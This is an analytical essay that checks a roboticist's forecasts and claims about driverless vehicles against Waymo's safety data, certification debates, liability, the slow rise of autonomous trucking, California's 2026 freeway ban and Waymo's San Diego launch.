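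Part of Waymo's advantage comes from its cars sometimes being empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes Jang compared and in 66% of those with human drivers, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that difference. This matters less for Christensen's claim, because having no passengers doesn't make a car less dangerous to pedestrians.

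Jang also shows how much the federal data depend on the companies' own accounts. Operators write the descriptions of their crashes and often leave out facts that they enter elsewhere on the same form. In 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment, the description didn't mention the airbag and made the crash look too minor to report. A researcher who relied on the descriptions alone would undercount serious crashes.

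Left turns were an old weakness of the mail carts. Jang found that crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes, and the federal forms offer no good way to check this category, so this result is less certain than the others.

Christensen's scepticism was reasonable when he voiced it. Waymo's main published comparison at about that time covered 7.1 million miles. Human drivers would have injured only two or three pedestrians over that distance, too few to show a difference. He also said that "almost none" coped well, which allows for exceptions, and Waymo has turned out to be one. Nobody can say whether there are others, because IIHS found that no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo's record also comes from favourable places.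 Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars stick to urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the cities has much snow.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and the national death rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths separately, and counts them together with serious injuries, a combined category that is down by 95%.

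### Certification before deployment

Christensen wants a guarantee of safety before the cars are on the road, and even a good crash record comes only afterward. He told his audience that small markers on a stop sign can make learned software read it as a 30 mph speed limit sign, so the car drives straight through the intersection. Such software learns which patterns of pixels tend to go with each sign, and a change that a person would ignore can alter the pattern enough to change how the software classifies the sign. He said companies won't be able to deploy their systems at scale until they can certify them.

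The example is weaker for a car with an HD map, because the map shows the stop sign and the car could stop even if its camera misread the sign. Christensen wants cars to do without HD maps, which would remove this safeguard, although a simpler map could also record the signs. He mentioned that the campus has 350 stop signs and that they get moved around, so a car can't rely on the map or the camera alone.

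Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, propose a practical way for an independent body to test cars before they are deployed on public roads. They tried their method on Autoware.Universe, a newer relative of the open-source software that Christensen's team adapted for its carts, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The software showed six of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. A test like this can expose a bad system quickly, but it is much less able to show that a good one is safe enough, because a system that crashes once in several million miles would probably pass every time.

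Waymo uses a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given version of its system poses no unreasonable risk. This is fairly close to what Christensen describes, except that Waymo sets the criteria and makes the decision itself. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that federal guidance gave nobody a means of evaluating an automated driving system, and it also criticised Arizona's oversight. Both findings support Christensen's view that somebody other than the developer should check.

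Waymo answers calls for delay by citing another RAND study, which found that deploying cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. The argument is strong if the cars are slightly safer, but nobody knows that before deployment, and certification is meant to find out. The obvious compromise is to start gradually, with a small fleet in a limited area.

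Christensen's claim has failed as a forecast, because Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles without the kind of guarantee he thought necessary. It may still be sound advice for companies that publish much less about their cars than Waymo does, or whose cars are much worse.

### Amazon, TuSimple, Cruise and the lost permits

Christensen supported his case with several companies that he said had run into serious trouble over certification. Amazon, he said, had built about 50,000 small delivery vehicles and had to take them off the road because it couldn't explain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) when they would fail. His laboratory then worked with Amazon on methods that could be certified, so he may have known the case firsthand, but he gave no source for the number. OSHA protects workers, so such a ruling would make most sense for vehicles operating around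 Amazon's own staff, and would be little evidence of whether they were safe for pedestrians.

Christensen blamed TuSimple's departure from the United States partly on its management and partly on its failure to certify its methods well enough. If both contributed, it is hard to know how much certification mattered.

He also said that California took Cruise's robotaxis off the road because the company had no certifiable methods, but the incidents he described suggest more ordinary mistakes. In one, a Cruise car with a green light drove into the path of an emergency vehicle because, by his account, the engineers had forgotten to write a rule giving emergency vehicles priority. In another, a car hit a person and reported it to the control centre, where nobody called 911. A mathematical guarantee about the driving software would not have changed how the control centre responded. Christensen drew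 much the same lesson, telling the audience not to let engineers run such a service alone. Certification would have to cover the control room as well as the car, as the NTSB's criticism of Uber also implies.

His broadest claim was that most companies other than Waymo had lost their California permits because of accidents. When Paz and colleagues wrote their paper in 2020, 66 companies could test in California with a safety driver and only three could test without one. If Christensen meant the larger group, dozens of companies would have lost their permits within four years. He may have meant the few that could test without a driver, where the loss of one or two permits would make a large difference.

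### Who pays when a car fails

Christensen's clearest statement on liability is from the 2018 interview. He told Uproxx that punitive damages, which American courts can award on top of compensation to punish a defendant, made other countries more attractive places to develop self-driving cars. He did not expect the United States to lead in adopting the cars.

The risk he described is real, and it grows when there is no safety driver. In Tempe, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, although its findings do not assign legal liability. A robotaxi has no operator on board to share the blame, so an injured person has more reason to sue the company. Yet Waymo now carries the public without safety drivers in five American metropolitan areas, so punitive damages have not kept the technology out of the country. They may still have discouraged smaller companies that could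 not survive one large award.

Insurance claims suggest that Waymo's ordinary liability costs are low. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with recent cars with modern safety equipment, they were 86% and 90% lower. Punitive damages are harder to insure against using such averages, because a single case of reckless conduct can produce an enormous award.

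Christensen has said little else about liability, and has not explained how responsibility should be divided among a car's maker, operator and owner. At Notre Dame he spoke mostly about the consequences for himself, saying twice that he would probably lose his job if one of the carts ran into somebody.

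## Where and when Christensen expected driverless vehicles

Christensen expected driverless vehicles to arrive first where driving is easiest. In 2018 he told Uproxx that trucks hauling containers along highways would come first, and that driverless vehicles on busy city streets were still a long way off. His main reason was that highway traffic is simpler, with no oncoming cars, pedestrians or scooters.

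He kept to this order at Notre Dame in 2024 and added two reasons for starting with trucks. In ThinkND's recording, he described people driving coast to coast on Interstate 40 half asleep, and said the United States had only seven available workers for every ten job openings. He expected a safety driver to stay on board for a long time and take over at roadworks, for example, while the computer drove the long stretches in between.

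This reasoning leaves out speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs almost seven times as much distance to brake to a stop from 65 mph as from 25 mph, and a loaded truck needs even more. A robotaxi that encounters a situation it can't handle on a city street can usually stop and wait for help, but stopping in a freeway lane is a serious hazard.

### His forecasts and what happened

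Christensen has put dates on many of his predictions.

| Year | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Fully automated, driverless transport in the US | 2020 | Wrong, apart from one robotaxi service in Phoenix |
| 2016 | Driverless cars | 2026–2031 | True of robotaxis in some cities, not of cars that drive anywhere |
| 2016 | People no longer own cars | 2036 | Open, with little sign of it |
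| 2018 | Driverless trucks on highways | 2020–2023 | Wrong in the US by about two years |
| 2018 | Self-parking cars | 2028 | Partly true |
| 2018 | Public transport transformed | 2028–2033 | Open, with little sign of it |
| 2024 | Trucks automated on long highway stretches | 2034 | Open, and plausible |
| 2024 | Fully autonomous cars for everyday use | 2034 or later | Wrong if robotaxis count, right so far if they don't |

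The first two forecasts come from the same interview, Government Technology's *San Diego Strives to Become Robotics Research Hub*, and are hard to reconcile. When asked about jobs, Christensen said the country would have driverless transport by 2020 and some truck and taxi drivers would lose work. Soon afterwards he said driverless cars were 10 to 15 years away, although he noted that Daimler, GM and Ford were promising them within five. He may have meant that commercial fleets would come first. He also predicted that children born then would never get to drive, which can't be checked until 2032, when those children turn 16.

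Christensen made the self-parking forecast in response to a question about cars that drop their owner off and park themselves, however far away the space is. Robotaxis already do something similar between trips, and some Teslas can leave a parking space when their owner summons them, but this is still well short of a private car finding its own space across town.

Whether his 2024 forecast was right depends most on how "fully autonomous" is defined. If it includes a level 4 robotaxi that works only within a set area, he was wrong when he said it, because Waymo was already carrying the public without a driver. He mentioned Waymo's permit in the same talk, so he probably meant a car that people could use for any journey. By that standard he has been right so far. He blamed the delay on the number of unusual situations that cars still couldn't handle, and these have continued to cause trouble.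 The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars meeting situations they have no set response for, even as the company expands.

In 2016, Christensen expected the driverless car to arrive between 2026 and 2031. By 2024, he thought 2034 was the earliest realistic date, even though robotaxis had become a working business in the meantime.

### Robotaxis came before trucks

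So far, the order of deployment has been close to the reverse of what Christensen expected, with Waymo carrying passengers through city traffic before taking them on freeways. Its driverless service began in Phoenix in 2020, according to Times of San Diego (2026), but it did not offer public rides on freeways until November 2025. It had been driving on California's highways for years by then, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

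Waymo's driverless taxis operate on a much larger scale than driverless trucks. Waymo announced in March 2026 that it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that September. Aurora, the American company furthest along with driverless highway freight, had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). Waymo reported more than 200 million miles, over 450 times as many, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

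Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, which fits Christensen's expectation that people would stay in the cab for some time. Paxton describes the industry of the early 2020s as full of failed startups and research projects, and sees the first signs of recovery only in 2026.

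Those signs are mostly orders and plans. The freight carrier Hirschbach has agreed to take 500 Aurora trucks. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Roush aims to build them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. The Chinese financial news site 中财网, in *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), puts Aurora's second-quarter revenue at $2 million and its loss at $270 million. Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of the year. Volvo and its partners have also launched a service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). But Herger (2026) observed in October, in *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45*, that driverless trucks were still rare on public roads.

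One likely explanation is that a robotaxi company can start with a few square miles, map them closely, keep speeds low and let a car stop when the software's confidence is low. A freight service is useful to a customer only once it covers a whole route between two cities at full speed. Christensen ranked the two jobs by how complicated the traffic is, but companies also had to consider how much harm a mistake could cause.

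### California's freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. The DMV called the vehicles an "imminent hazard" to the public because they kept driving into construction zones where people were working. Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5, before the ban.

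The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

Similar incidents had occurred on May 18, and Waymo paused its freeway rides that month. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen times its cars had entered closed work zones, and it resumed freeway service later in the year. The DMV concluded in November that the company's earlier corrections had not worked. It will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates an effective fix, but has set no date.

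Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway service everywhere else. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo operates in 13 areas in total according to Aguilar Prieto, or 15 according to Potter. Rides on ordinary streets continue, and so do freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

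Christensen gave roadworks as an example of when a truck would need its safety driver. The ban therefore supports his caution about removing that person, but it weakens his description of highways as easy. A highway may be simple for a hundred miles and then have a closed lane and a crew on foot. A driverless car's software has to recognise that change at 65 mph without a driver's help.

### Waymo reaches San Diego

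Waymo opened to public riders in San Diego, Christensen's own city, on September 1, 2026, according to KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026). The service covers about 40 square miles, from Pacific Beach and Point Loma through Mission Valley and downtown to Barrio Logan. It launched without freeway or airport trips, so riders lost little from the freeway ban. Waymo had said the year before that it would not go as far north as La Jolla, so the planned area excluded the crowded UC San Diego campus that Christensen chose as a hard test.

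Mayor Todd Gloria welcomed Waymo's plan for robotaxis in San Diego when the company announced it, according to Government Technology's *Waymo Maps Its Plans for Robotaxis in San Diego, Calif* (2025). But on September 14, two weeks after the launch, the city council voted unanimously to urge the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, as Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reports. Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, connects the vote to recent cases in which driverless taxis obstructed emergency crews. Councilmembers Sean Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert appeared that day with transport workers and labour leaders, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026).

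On November 17, a Waymo car got stuck on the trolley tracks near the County Center/Little Italy station. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a registry of incidents, the car reversed through the lowered gate to get clear of an approaching train, damaging the gate. There is no report that the train hit the car. Backing through the gate was probably the best choice left by then, and the mistake was stopping on the tracks. The next day, Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that transport officials were citing both this incident and the freeway ban to argue for more local control.

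The council can only ask, because the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission issue the permits. Local officials know their trolley crossings and fire stations better than a state agency does, but separate rules for each city would make it hard to run a service across a metropolitan area. In *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, Hatlestad (2026), a campaigner for the climate group San Diego 350, objects that Waymo keeps much of its data on stalled cars confidential. The state could publish that data without giving cities a veto, and doing so would help settle how often the cars delay an ambulance or a bus.

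Christensen does not appear to have commented publicly on the launch, the ban or the trolley incident. His most recent known remarks on robotaxis, made to GovTech in February 2025, were about mapping and local driving habits and included no new forecast.

### Shared cars, smaller buses and less parking

Christensen expects driverless vehicles to change the city as well as the car. At Notre Dame he called buying a car "the worst decision of your life", because cars are the second-largest household expense, after housing, and his own is nearly always parked. He would rather use a service that sends a vehicle suited to each trip, such as an old car for groceries, a fancy one for a date or a truck for a visit to Ikea.

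He wants to apply the same idea to buses. In 2018 he proposed replacing each bus with five to ten smaller vehicles that could stop much closer to people's homes. He also expected demand for parking to fall. He saw no need for garages in downtown San Diego, because a car could leave and come back at four o'clock, and he said he wouldn't invest in a new parking structure.

He also claimed in 2016 that driverless cars would let existing roads carry twice as many vehicles. A busy freeway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. Doubling that would mean one every 0.9 seconds, with only about 20 metres between cars at 65 mph. Vehicles could drive that close together more safely if each one signalled by radio to those behind it when it was about to brake. Two years later, Christensen acknowledged that even a single car without the radio link could be a problem. Old cars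 stay on the road for many years, so the full gain is a long way off.

Christensen expected San Diego to charge for road use by time of day to keep rush hour manageable, so a delivery at 8 a.m. would cost more than one at a quieter hour. Such a charge doesn't depend on driverless cars. Stockholm has had one since 2007, and traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth.

### Empty cars and full buses

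The main evidence against this picture is how far robotaxis drive empty. Hatlestad reports that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of the 121 million miles they drove in California over 18 months, and Hubbard finds a similar share in the state's latest data. At that rate, carrying someone one mile takes almost two miles of driving. If every car trip in San Diego worked this way, traffic would nearly double and use up all the extra road space Christensen hoped for. A larger fleet might drive a smaller share of its miles empty, because the next passenger would usually be closer. Human ride-hail drivers also drive extra miles between fares, but people who drive themselves add far fewer.

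Removing parking would make the problem worse. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) describes a simulation by researchers at UC Irvine and UC Berkeley of 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. The fleet drove 564,650 km a day when the cars could not wait at the kerb between rides, and less when they could. The simulation also supports part of Christensen's case, since each car served 40 trips a day and a city of such cars would need far fewer parking spaces, though it would still need some near passengers.

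Christensen's plan to replace buses with driverless cars works best where buses run nearly empty. Ten cars can replace a bus carrying 50 people only if five strangers share each car, but a Waymo ride normally carries a single party. With one or two people per car, the same passengers would need 25 to 50 cars. That would work poorly at rush hour, though it might suit a quiet suburb late at night.

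Robotaxis may also draw people away from better ways to travel. Critics in Streetsblog USA's *San Diego Is Latest California City to Welcome Waymo* (2025) point out that about half of ride-hail trips replace walking, cycling or other greener travel. That figure covers all ride-hailing, so the share for robotaxis could differ. Hatlestad says Waymo's average trip in California is about 3.9 miles, which she considers an easy distance for a bus or a bicycle. That distance is also well within Christensen's definition of micro-mobility, so Hatlestad and Christensen want to serve the same trips by different means.

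Hatlestad wants a fee on empty miles, much like Christensen's charge for driving at busy times. She notes that California's climate plan calls for each resident to drive 25% less by 2030 than in 2019. Electric robotaxis don't help meet that target if they add miles. San Diego's transit board has voted to oppose Waymo's expansion without local oversight, and the city's taxi workers fear losing their livelihoods, as Christensen predicted in 2016 that they would.

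Older people could gain the most. Christensen pointed out in 2018 that 10,000 Americans turn 65 every day, and many of them will eventually have to stop driving. A robotaxi can take them to a doctor or a friend without their having to ask for a lift, if they live inside the service area. It can't help them down the front steps or carry a walking frame, so some would still need a person to come along.
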